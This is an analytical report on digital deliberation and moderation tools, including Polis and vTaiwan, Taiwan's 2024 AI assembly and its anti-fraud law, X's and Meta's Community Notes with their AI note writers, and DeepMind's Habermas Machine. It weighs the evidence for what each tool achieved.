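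Polis can record the wrong opinion for an author because it counts everyone who submits a statement as agreeing with it, and people sometimes post a view to see how others react. Gelauff used authors' other votes to predict their opinion of their own statements, and predicted disagreement in 18.5% of the cases where a prediction was possible. These predictions are guesses, but Polis could record authors' actual opinions by asking them to vote on their own statements.

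### Does the map represent people fairly?

Grossi, whose work received funding from two Dutch provinces through a Polis project, asks whether the standard methods behind the map suit a democratic purpose. Missing votes are filled in with averages, so someone who has voted on 10 of 128 statements is assigned 118 average opinions they never expressed, which can make them look more moderate than they are. Principal component analysis keeps the total loss of information small, but it doesn't guarantee that the loss is spread evenly. It may put a few people with unusual views in a misleading place because doing so adds little to the total loss. K-means can similarly put someone in a group whose centre is far from their own views.

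These objections concern what the methods promise, and Grossi doesn't measure how often the methods mislead anyone. The objections still matter because participants and officials read the map as a picture of the public.

One alternative to an opinion map is to choose a short list of statements that represents the participants. Researchers have defined "represents" in two main ways. Under proportionality, a group that makes up a sixth of the participants should get about a sixth of the list. Under diversity, as many participants as possible should approve of at least one statement on the list.

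Suppose the groups of 100 and 20 approve none of the same statements, and the list has room for two. A common proportional rule gives each person 1 point for the first listed statement they support, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. Once the list has one statement the large group supports, a second would add 100 × 1/2, or 50 points, while one for the small group would add 20, so the large group gets both places. With room for six, the large group's sixth statement would add only 100 × 1/6, about 17 points, so the small group gets one place. The diversity rule counts only whether each person supports at least one listed statement, so it gives each group one of the first two places.

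Neither rule is neutral, but each has an openly stated aim, and critics can check whether the list achieves it. There is some evidence that people notice the difference. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat in which a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary from this family of methods than by one from Polis. AI-written summaries are another option, but Grossi is wary of using them for important decisions because nobody can practically retrace how a language model reached its wording.

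### Taiwan's protesters get a platform

Taiwan has the longest record of using Polis for national laws. In spring 2014, students and activists occupied government buildings for more than three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China. The government then asked the protesters for a better way to consult young people. Volunteers from g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of programmers and activists, built vTaiwan, a process that combined online discussion with public meetings.

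An agency usually brought the issue to vTaiwan. Volunteers published the material, and the agency had seven days to answer questions in its field. A working group then met, with a live broadcast and transcript, to turn the discussion into recommendations. The agency published a draft and then had to reply in writing to specific suggestions. When an issue had no clear direction yet, vTaiwan first used Polis to find out what people thought.

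The best-known case is Taiwan's 2015 consultation on Uber. According to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018), participants soon split into a group that supported Uber and another, about twice as large, that opposed it. They then began writing statements that could win votes from both sides, on subjects such as passenger safety and insurance. Seven statements won almost universal approval. Audrey Tang, a programmer who had helped the 2014 protesters and later became digital minister, took them to meetings with Uber, taxi drivers and experts. The government adopted rules along similar lines.

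Some of the seven points were easy to support because they were vague. Uber and a taxi driver can both want "a fair regulatory regime" and disagree completely about what is fair. Others were more useful, including a proposal that drivers should be free to join several fleets and platforms. The map helped people find these points, but the negotiators still had to turn them into law. Polis's weighting rule, which favours popular statements, can't explain the agreement, because Polis still chose statements at random in 2015.

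### What the 80 percent success rate means

By August 2018 the organisers had counted 26 cases and reported that 80% had led to "decisive government action". This is a high rate for a process the government could ignore, but the figure is the organisers' own and depends on what they count as action.

In March 2016 about 450 people used vTaiwan to work on rules for online alcohol sales, which the finance ministry had failed to settle in four years. They proposed card payments, a limited number of sellers and collection from convenience stores, where staff could check ages. By late April the government had put the suggestions into a draft bill. A new president took office the next month, her administration withdrew all pending bills, and this one never became law. Whether the case counts as a success depends on whether "action" means a bill or a law. Yang and Bachmann later credited vTaiwan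 with contributing to 26 pieces of legislation, the same number as the organisers' 2018 total of *cases*, which included the abandoned bill.

The selection of cases is an even bigger problem. In g0v's *vTaiwan 外媒採訪常見 QA*, a shared document of answers for foreign journalists, a volunteer called Billy attributes the early successes to Jaclyn Tsai, the minister who had proposed the project. Tsai picked bills she wanted to pass, sent them to vTaiwan and then used her authority to get the results through the administration. If a minister chooses issues on which she already wants to act, a high rate of action is weak evidence that citizens changed her mind. They may well have changed the details, which is a real but narrower kind of influence.

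One volunteer wrote that vTaiwan had no real power over the government and could not require officials to answer or improve anything. Another, Lisa, said that it relied too much on the minister. Jason Hsu, an opposition legislator who had helped to start vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth". The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan*, an account by the organisation behind Polis, says that staff from the responsible agencies must take part, but officials can attend a discussion without adopting its conclusions.

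The process shrank as political support weakened. Tsai Ing-wen's administration used it only for digital issues, and a legislator from her own party said it had come "close to death" at times. By December 2019 its weekly meetings usually drew four to eight people. It was still active in December 2024, when it helped run a discussion of Taiwan's planned basic law on AI, again using Polis to show where participants agreed.

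### A duty to answer

The government's own petition platform, Join, gives citizens a firmer claim to a response. If a petition gets more than 5,000 signatures, an agency that has agreed to take part must explain point by point why it accepts or rejects the proposal. By 2018 Join had nearly five million users in a population of 23 million, while about 200,000 people had taken part in vTaiwan.

More than 10,000 people voted in a Polis conversation about one petition, which proposed caning as a punishment for drunk driving, sexual assault and child abuse. They split into supporters, opponents and people who thought caning too mild, but all three groups agreed on statements about prevention. Officials began considering devices that stop a drunk person from starting a car. A yes-or-no petition would probably not have revealed this agreement. However, focusing on the consensus also let officials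 avoid the petitioners' question about caning.

A written refusal doesn't in itself give petitioners influence, but they can publish it, challenge its reasons and ask legislators to intervene. Few consultations offer even a written refusal. Beth Noveck, whose laboratory at New York University kept a list of dozens of similar projects around the world, said that most don't bind governments and so have trouble gaining credibility with citizens. Organisers could make success rates more informative by recording every proposal, the official reply and the final law. They would also need to record what the agency had planned beforehand, because a government that adopts its own idea after a consultation hasn't been influenced by it.

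### The 2024 assembly on AI and online information

In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry held an online assembly on how large platforms should use AI to protect the integrity of information. Participants talked in small groups on a video platform from Stanford University instead of using Polis. The platform timed speakers and encouraged quieter members to contribute.

*「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, reports that the organisers sent 200,000 text messages to randomly chosen people and received 1,760 valid replies, a rate of 0.9%. They selected participants to match the population by gender, age and region, and separately recruited about 50 people from the digital industry. On 23 March, 447 people attended both sessions in 44 groups. Despite the random invitations, the assembly was unusually educated,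 as the organisers had not matched for education and about 88% of those surveyed had a college or graduate degree.

Participants read a handbook, discussed policy options that the organisers had prepared and put questions to experts. They rated the options before and after.

| Proposal | Support afterwards | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should use new technology to detect AI-generated content | 89% | +2.6 |
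| The government should impose heavy fines when platforms' misuse of AI harms information integrity | 85.5% | −4.4 |
| The government should suspend AI systems that break the standards until they pass a review | 83.5% | −6.9 |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 55.6% | −27.5 |

Large majorities supported most of the measures before anyone had discussed them, so the discussion didn't create the demand for regulation. Support usually fell a little afterwards. The discussion may have made people more careful, and the sharp fall in support for disclosing algorithms suggests that they reconsidered some answers. After the discussion, 85% said that platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity and 86% said that the government should. Many people must have agreed with both, which makes these results hard to use.

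The cabinet proposed an anti-fraud bill soon afterwards. The legislature passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act on 16 July 2024, and the president promulgated it on 31 July. According to AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan Grapples with Intensifying Cybercrime* (2025), the law mainly requires large advertising platforms to verify advertisers, disclose their identities, remove scam adverts quickly and publish a yearly transparency report. The law also makes platforms share liability in some cases.

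### Did scam adverts fall by 94 percent?

Tang, who was digital minister until May 2024, says the government "translated those ideas into law" and that adverts impersonating other people then fell by more than 94% within 12 months. These adverts often used the faces of well-known business figures to sell fake investments.

The ministry's own scans support the number. *United Against Fraud* (2026), from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, reports that detected impersonation adverts fell 98%, from a peak of 38,139 a week in 2024 to about 670 a week in June 2026. However, almost any later figure looks good compared with the worst week. Detections were already above 30,000 a week in May 2024, more than two months before the law was promulgated. Weekly figures for that June and July would show whether the decline started before the law.

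Other official counts, which cover investment scams more broadly, fell less or rose. Police reported 47,983 adverts to Meta and Google in the second quarter of 2024, according to 內政部警政署's notice *公布113年第二季網路廣告平臺業者刊登違法投資廣告 國內知名人士重複遭冒用* (2024). A year later the two companies removed 26,492, about 45% fewer, according to police figures reported by Taipei Times (2025). 陳 (2025) reported that the financial regulator's count for January to May 2025 was 7.1% higher than a year before. These numbers partly measure how hard officials looked, since better reporting can raise them while the problem shrinks. The ministry's scans are also an imperfect measure, because they miss adverts that scammers have learned to disguise.

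Money lost is a better measure of harm. 魯闍 (2026), in *數字會說話！「打詐有成」兩年財損狂降71% 一頁式購物暴增733%成新威脅*, compared police figures with those of August 2024. Two years later, monthly losses to phone and online fraud had fallen by 71%, and losses to fake investments by 89%. Losses to fake shopping pages and posts had risen by 733% but made up only about 9% of the total. Some criminals had probably changed methods, but not enough to offset the improvement.

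In another talk Tang went further, saying that deepfake impersonation scams had fallen by more than 94% and that the problem was "close to solved". A fall in detected adverts doesn't show that the problem is close to solved. King of Computer Media's *Meta announced its anti-fraud results in Taiwan* (2026) reports that Meta removed more than 3.1 million scam adverts in Taiwan between January and mid-July 2026, or roughly 110,000 a week. Many may never have reached users, but criminals were still trying to run them. Opposition legislators, quoted in 三立新聞網's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*, put scam losses over two years at NT$164.3 billion and complained that fines averaged only NT$31,000 a case.

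### How much of the fall can the assembly claim?

The law plausibly caused part of the decline. It gave the ministry power over companies that had profited from the adverts, and Taipei Times (2025) reports that officials fined Meta NT$16 million (about US$533,000) in 2025 for failing to disclose information about advertisers.

But several other measures started earlier. Taipei Times (2024) reported that police had asked platforms to remove about 50,000 investment adverts in the second half of 2023, after an earlier law took effect. The ministry began scanning for scams that December and opened a mailbox for reporting impersonations of public figures in late May 2024. In June 2025 it attributed the decline to its AI scanning (Taipei Times, 2025). Meta introduced facial recognition to catch fake celebrity adverts, and bank staff began questioning customers about suspicious transfers. Nobody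 has separated the effects of these measures from those of the later law.

The assembly deserves a still smaller share of the credit, because only what it changed in the law counts. It could have had some influence, since the bill followed within about two months. Participants backed fines and labels for AI-generated content, and the draft made platforms disclose deepfakes in adverts. But the proposals in the ministry's report don't include identity checks on advertisers, one of the law's central requirements. Police and regulators had also been pressing platforms about scam adverts for months.

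The assembly may have mattered more politically. It gave ministers evidence that people still supported regulation after hearing objections to it, and the ministry discussed the results with large technology companies on 17 April. That could have helped a small country face companies as large as Meta and Google. To claim that the assembly also influenced the text of the law, the ministry would have to identify a clause that its drafters added or changed because of what participants said.

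## Did Community Notes hand moderation from the platform to its users?

Users of the social network X can write short notes that correct or explain other people's posts. X displays a note under the post once enough users who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful. No employee has to approve it, so their agreement takes effect automatically, whereas a government can ignore what the participants in a Polis conversation agree on. The company, then called Twitter, started the system as a pilot named Birdwatch in January 2021, and notes have appeared in ordinary users' feeds since late 2022. By June 2026, about 1.4 million people had written or rated at least one note.

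Community Notes aimed to let users, rather than the company, decide which posts are misleading. That is only part of moderation, because a note leaves the post online and X kept the power to remove it. De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) found in *The trust-consensus paradox* that contributors sometimes write notes to point out that a post breaks X's own rules, for example because it is an undisclosed gambling advert, and the post stays up anyway.

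### How X decides which notes to display

Contributors begin by rating other people's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. They can write their own once their ratings have matched the final verdicts often enough. The software then looks for the numbers that best reproduce everybody's ratings in a formula, which Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) set out in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*:

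predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The overall average reflects how readily contributors rate notes as helpful, and leniency is how far one person departs from that average. Each viewpoint is a positive or negative number, and two people get similar numbers if they have tended to like and dislike the same notes. The software isn't given data on contributors' politics, but in practice negative numbers correspond to left-leaning raters and positive ones to right-leaning raters.

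When a rater and a note are on the same political side, the last term is positive and accounts for the support that comes from shared politics. X uses the helpfulness term to decide whether to display the note, with a threshold of 0.4. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) checked this threshold in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* by recalculating scores from public data, which now run to June 2026. They found that no note scoring below 0.4 had ended up on display.

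Suppose 80 left-leaning people with a viewpoint of −1 and 20 right-leaning people with a viewpoint of +1 rate two notes. Assume the overall average rating is 0.3 and nobody is especially lenient or strict.

| | Helpful votes from the left | Helpful votes from the right | Share of helpful votes | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | −0.5 | 0.2 |
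| Note 2 | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |

For note 1, the formula predicts a rating of 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 from the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 from the right, matching the actual ratings. Both notes have the same share of helpful votes, but X would display only note 2.

In this simplified case, a note's helpfulness score is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus 0.3, however many raters each side has. A thousand more left-leaning supporters would not raise note 1's score. The two sides' support doesn't have to be equal, and a note that everyone on the left and half of those on the right found helpful would score 0.45 and pass.

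The real calculation is more cautious because it penalises large values for helpfulness and viewpoints. The penalty is five times as heavy for helpfulness, so the software attributes support for a note to raters' politics wherever it can. The penalty also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. In effect, a note needs at least ten ratings to appear, and a separate filter holds back notes whose early ratings split sharply along political lines.

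### What a displayed note does to a post

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether notes work. The researchers followed 40,078 posts from March to June 2023. Contributors had proposed notes for all of them, but X displayed notes on only 6,757. The researchers compared each of these 6,757 posts with a weighted average of posts without a displayed note whose views, likes, replies and reposts had grown in the same way until the note appeared. They estimated the note's effect from the gap that opened afterwards.

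| Measure | Change in growth after the note appeared | Change in the post's total |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The figures in the second column are much smaller because notes arrive late. Without a note, the average post would have received 2,234 reposts, and about three-quarters of those had already happened by the time the note appeared. Notes that appeared within 12 hours of the post cut its total reposts by about 25%. Notes that took more than 47 hours made practically no difference, and views of these posts grew slightly faster afterwards, perhaps because the note drew attention to them.

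The twins might be a poor comparison if the failed notes were mostly on true posts. Slaughter and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only posts whose failed notes had scored well, and the results barely changed. The results don't show what a note would do on posts that never get one. An earlier study, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, found no evidence that introducing the system had reduced engagement with misleading posts overall. The two findings are compatible, since a note can slow a post's spread but appear too late to reduce its total engagement much.

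Delay remained a problem after 2023. De la Fuente and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, found a median of 15.6 hours between a post and its note in the year to March 2025.

### Why most notes never appear

According to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, 9.4% of the notes written between January 2024 and June 2026 ended up rated helpful, and 87.1% were still waiting for more ratings. By October 2026 the waiting share was 88%. In X's figures for June, slightly more than half of the waiting notes had fewer than ten ratings, which suggests that too few people had looked at them. The rest seem to have had enough raters but not enough agreement.

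Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, collected posts on X that made false claims about the vote. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that only 13 carried a note and that 93.1% did not, which implies a sample of just under 190. Elon Musk, who owns X, had promoted at least four of the false claims, and none of those posts had a note. The 93.1% is a share of sampled posts, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) makes clear, although NewsGuard called it a share of false claims. It can't be applied to X as a whole, because nobody has a full list of the platform's false posts to sample at random.

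De la Fuente and colleagues found a similar pattern in 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about two hurricanes that hit the United States in 2024. The posts together had more than 111 million views. Five had a note, and the median delay was 46 hours.

### Correct notes that one side rejects

More raters would help notes that nobody has looked at. They would do less for notes on partisan subjects, because the formula measures agreement and does not measure accuracy. Suppose somebody writes an accurate correction to a false rumour that pleases the right, and all the left-leaning raters in the example above find it helpful but only 20% of the right-leaning ones do. The correction scores 0.3 and stays hidden. The same would happen to a correction that embarrassed the left.

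The researcher Renée DiResta describes such a case in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). While officials were counting votes for mayor of Los Angeles, an influencer posted screenshots of the Associated Press's changing totals as evidence of fraud, and Musk helped spread the allegation. The AP, the state's governor and law enforcement officials disputed it, and professional fact-checkers quickly published explanations. Several contributors wrote notes, but none passed.

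De la Fuente and colleagues found the same pattern when they reviewed the 25 notes about the 2024 American elections that had attracted the most votes. They judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and within X's guidelines, and X had displayed two. The sample is small and deliberately contains the most disputed notes, so it can't show how often the system fails, but it does show that many votes aren't enough to get a sound note displayed.

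The notes that do appear are usually reliable. Medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes about Covid-19 accurate. X's rule results in few false corrections, but it also keeps many true ones from appearing. This is a defensible choice for a company that many users suspect of taking sides, and DiResta thinks a correction from other users can reach people who dismiss professional fact-checkers. But the rule leaves the system weakest during elections, when false claims matter a great deal and the two sides agree on very little.

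### How a displayed note can disappear

X keeps recalculating notes' scores as new ratings arrive, so a displayed note can later be hidden. Chuai and colleagues studied 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and found that 30.2% were later hidden. Notes on political and health posts, and on posts by influential accounts, were more likely to be hidden. Once a note was visible, people who shared its author's outlook supported it more, and more people with opposing views voted against it.

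The formula protects displayed notes poorly against this. Raters from one side can get a note removed, although they can't get one displayed on their own. If 60 more right-leaning people rate note 2 in the example unhelpful, the right's approval falls from 80% to 20% and the note's score falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

Some users have tried to organise such crowds. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) documents how Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers, asked its subscribers to vote against a note on one of its X posts. The post claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. The note was rated helpful about three hours after it was proposed and lost that status roughly a day later. The reporters found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and another channel.

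In a similar case, an influencer with more than 100,000 followers objected to a note on a claim that Hurricane Milton was "manufactured". Within an hour, unhelpful ratings surged and the note disappeared. De la Fuente and colleagues also counted 24 appeals in 2024 by Jackson Hinkle, whose posts had received more notes than almost any other user's. Half of the appealed posts no longer have a visible note. The appeals probably contributed, but notes on political posts by well-known accounts often disappear without an appeal. The same researchers found no strong evidence that foreign governments had manipulated ratings effectively.

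### AI writers join the crowd

On 2 September 2025 X let the first AI writer into Community Notes, a program that drafts notes and submits them for human contributors to rate. Its developers describe the rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). AI writers can work only on posts that users have flagged, by requesting a note or by questioning the post in a reply, for instance by asking X's chatbot Grok whether it is true. A new writer has to pass automated checks on 50 notes. After that, its daily limit depends on its "hit rate", the share of its notes that contributors rate helpful minus the share they reject. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day and 20% allows 500. X labels the notes as AI-generated for the contributors who rate them.

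Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI note writer on the live platform for three months. They compared the 1,614 notes it published on 1,597 posts with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. On the scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.1 higher than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. This difference matters because the Community Notes formula requires support from both sides.

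Even so, X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. Most of the human notes were written first, since people can write about a post before anyone has flagged it, and they had almost twice as many ratings on average. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores (0.21 against 0.18), but the difference in how many would have been displayed was too small to be reliable. The AI notes did best on posts about health and conspiracy theories and had no clear advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

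A larger comparison, *AI Writers on Community Notes* by the American think tank R Street, seems more favorable to AI. It covers 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026.

| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed, as a share of all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rated helpful, as a share of notes that got a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings used for each displayed note | 304 | 908 |

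AI and human writers didn't cover the same posts. AI writers receive posts that users have already marked as suspicious, while people write about whatever they like. In 17.6% of the human notes, the writer argued that the post was *not* misleading, which AI writers can't do. Leaving those notes out would raise the human display rate to 11% at most, so they explain only a little of the gap. The choice of posts may explain much more, since Li and Bakker found a lower display rate for AI notes when both kinds of writer covered the same posts.

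R Street also found that in about half of the negative ratings of AI notes, raters said the post didn't need a note. One AI note, for example, correctly identified the origin of a cartoon character in a post that was only a joke. Raters were less likely to complain of bias or speculation than they were with human notes. AI writers seem to be better at checking claims than at recognising when a post isn't making a serious one.

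### The company behind the bots

R Street warned that a few unknown operators might control a growing share of what users see. This happened within weeks. Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. It described their operators as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers.

In an item for *Briefing*, DiResta and two Indicator journalists reported that in September six accounts run by X had written 55% of all the human and AI notes rated helpful, and more than 90% of the notes that AI writers contributed (DiResta, 2026). They checked the public data for the accounts listed in the code of a program called the Community Writer. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company that runs X, had presented the program in a paper.

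The Community Writer first predicts which flagged posts are likely to get a displayed note. Two versions of Grok research those posts and draft notes, one of them specially trained on what contributors have found helpful. Other models then reject weak drafts. If the early ratings of a submitted note look bad, the program deletes it to avoid wasting contributors' time.

Most of the selection therefore happens before any person sees a draft. In June 2026 the largest stream of flagged posts contained 682,889 posts, and the prediction model discarded 83% of them. The program drafted notes for 76,787 posts and submitted notes on 8,981. Contributors approved notes on 946. Most of the discarded posts probably needed no correction, but the model also discarded about a quarter of the posts in that stream for which people had written successful notes.

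### Has X taken its power back?

DiResta and the Indicator journalists argue that X set out to give its users the power to decide what is misleading and has now reclaimed much of it. They acknowledge that a diverse group of human raters still has to approve each note, but they object that X competes on better terms than anyone else. An outside developer has to pay to use Grok or to search X for evidence, while the company's engineers can do both for free. The Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts in June to get some 3,600 notes displayed, an output few volunteers could afford. Its success rate, about 9% once deleted notes are included, is similar to that of other leading bots and lower than that of some prolific human writers. DiResta has an interest in the matter because she runs a rival AI writer, but the figures come from X's paper and public data.

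X's developers reply that their program uses the same public interface and obeys the same limits as any other AI writer. They say human contributors remain the "ultimate authority" because their ratings determine which notes appear. Contributors' past ratings also train the program, and users' requests guide where it looks. Keith Coleman, who runs the project at X and co-wrote the paper, had told Indicator in May that people "clearly value" AI notes, citing the growing number on display.

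The developers also say that AI covers posts that people would have missed. In June, 42% of the posts with a displayed note had no note proposed by a human, and 30% had none proposed by an AI. But people might have written notes on some of the 42% if AI hadn't, because someone who finds a good AI note has no reason to write another.

The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% between the start of September 2025, just before the first AI writer arrived, and 20 September 2026. If X's accounts wrote 55% of the later notes, then for every 100 notes displayed before, they wrote about 102 a year later and everybody else, including the other bots, wrote 84. By this rough calculation, AI brought a large net gain, but the number of displayed notes written by people appears to have fallen by at least a sixth. AI notes may have discouraged human writers or drawn raters away from human-written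 notes. Newcomers were also giving up sooner, even before AI writers could have had much effect. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 40% of people who wrote their first note in late 2023 were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in late 2024.

Raters still decide each case, as X says. They can reject any note the Community Writer proposes, and the formula would make it hard for X to get an openly partisan one displayed. But raters can only judge the notes that get written, and X now drafts most of the corrections people see. It also sets the threshold, the limits on AI writers and the streams of posts they receive. Contributors can write notes on posts that X leaves out, as they did on the 30% of posts without an AI note. If fewer of them do so, X's choice of what to correct will matter more.

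No one has shown that X uses this position to protect its owner or favour one party. The lack of notes on Musk's false election claims isn't good evidence that it does, since the requirement for agreement blocks many partisan corrections regardless of who wrote the post. Researchers could look for a slant by taking the posts on which human notes succeeded and checking whether the Community Writer skipped one side's posts more often.

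They could do this because X publishes the algorithm and its data. Nearly everything known about Community Notes, including the criticism, depends on those releases. But while the data showed in May that a handful of accounts dominated, outsiders learned who ran them only when X chose to disclose it. If X had required AI writers to name their operator, a small addition to the existing label, users would have known months earlier.

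### Meta copies the formula

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop paying outside organisations to check facts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the United States. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the programme had led to "too much censorship", a claim that professional fact-checkers reject. Meta launched its own Community Notes that April, using X's open-source algorithm. Its *Community Notes* page mentions people's ratings as one clue to whether they have different views.

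The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide American vote since the change. In an Indicator review of the election notes, *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) found that the volunteers corrected politicians but behaved differently from professional fact-checkers. The formula can't prevent this, because it favors notes that people on both sides find helpful, and those notes may add background or comment instead of checking the claim.

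X had no comparable network of professional fact-checkers, so its notes were mostly an addition. In the United States, Meta's notes replaced professional fact-checking, so it is fair to compare them with what the professionals would have caught. Meta is considering the same replacement elsewhere. In September 2026 it began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, though it has set no date for ending professional checks there. Meta's Oversight Board called Community Notes an inadequate replacement for fact-checking, according to an article in The Straits Times from the news agency AFP. AFP takes part in Meta's remaining fact-checking programme and would lose work if it closed.

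Professionals and volunteers also depend on each other. Contributors on X often cite fact-checkers' articles, and R Street found that AI writers rely heavily on Reuters, the BBC and specialist sites such as Snopes. DiResta's bot often has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish what an election official has already explained, because many government websites block automated visitors. If platforms stop funding professional fact-checks, the volunteers and bots that take over will have fewer to cite.

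## Can language models say what a group agrees on without hiding dissent?

Polis and Community Notes can only choose among sentences that somebody has submitted. A language model can write a statement that nobody in the group proposed, and it can process thousands of free-form answers that officials would never have time to read. But its operator influences the wording of the group's opinion, and people who read only the result can't tell whose views it leaves out.

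### How the Habermas Machine drafts a group statement

Google DeepMind named its Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it in Britain on small groups, usually of five people, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

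1. Each participant spends five minutes privately writing an opinion. The average length is 65 words.
2. A language model drafts many statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule and shows the group the best drafts.
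5. The participants rank these drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winner. The first model uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and steps 3 to 5 repeat.
7. The participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Language models often produce several versions of one idea, which can split its supporters' votes, so the voting rule compares statements in pairs. Suppose three people favour a compromise and two favour a tougher statement. The model drafts the compromise in three wordings, and each of its supporters likes a different one best. If the software counted only first choices, the tougher statement would win with two votes, against one for each wording. In pairwise comparisons, every wording of the compromise beats the tougher statement three to two.

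In step 3, the second model estimates how each person would vote. If it misjudges what somebody wants, the statement that person would have preferred may never reach the real ballot.

### What happened in the British experiments

In all, 5,734 people took part. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. These mediators received some training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries and no more likely to include the minority's view.

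This is a modest lead over people who weren't professional mediators. The machine's speed advantage is larger, since it took seconds rather than the several minutes the mediators took.

The comparison with human mediators had no critique stage, but other experiments showed that critiques help. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original in 64% to 68% of cases, depending on the batch of participants. They might have liked whatever came last, so the researchers ran another test in which some of the later statements ignored the critiques. Groups ranked those statements below the ones that used the critiques.

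Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's, so a group split four to one scores 60 points and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by about eight points, equivalent to one person joining the larger side in every five groups. The score didn't change in groups that only read and rated each other's opinions. But opinions also converged in rounds that the human mediators won, so mediation in general, not AI specifically, may explain the change.

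To measure how much weight the machine gave minority views, Tessler and colleagues converted each text into numbers, placed it on a line from disagreement to agreement, and calculated how far the group statement leaned towards each side. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which matched their share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones, which exceeded it.

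This is good evidence that the machine didn't just side with the majority. However, a statement's position on a line doesn't show whether it includes the minority's reasons. One person may oppose votes at 16 because teenagers know too little about politics, and another because teenagers already face too much pressure. Both people would have the same position on the line, and a statement could be placed fairly relative to them without mentioning either reason. People's own opinions also moved towards the majority somewhat more often than towards the minority.

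The researchers repeated the experiment with 200 people selected to match the British population by the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that organises citizens' assemblies. The results over three weekly sessions were similar. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit didn't change. But participants heard no expert evidence and the machine can't check facts, so a group that starts with a false belief may end with a well-written statement of it.

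These results are early, and the machine used Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022 that is far weaker than today's models. The machine still did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a newer general-purpose model, mainly because DeepMind had trained it on participants' own rankings. The experiments also involved no real decision, so participants had little reason to misstate their opinions to shift the outcome.

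### A list in place of a single statement

A deeply divided group may not have one statement worth agreeing on. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write a short list of statements in which every sizeable subgroup should find its own view. With 100 people and five statements, each statement has to represent 20 people.

1. The model looks for the statement that 20 people can rate as highly as possible, judged by the least satisfied of the 20.
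2. The software assigns the statement to the 20 people who like it most and sets them aside.
3. The model repeats the search among the remaining 80 people, then among 60, and so on until everyone has a statement.

The method guarantees that if 20 people would all rate some possible statement at least 4 out of 5, at least one of them will get a statement that they rate 4 or higher. All 20 are still available at the start of the first round in which the software sets any of them aside, so the model could write the statement that they all rate at least 4. It must therefore find a statement that 20 people rate at least that highly, and everyone set aside in that round is among those people.

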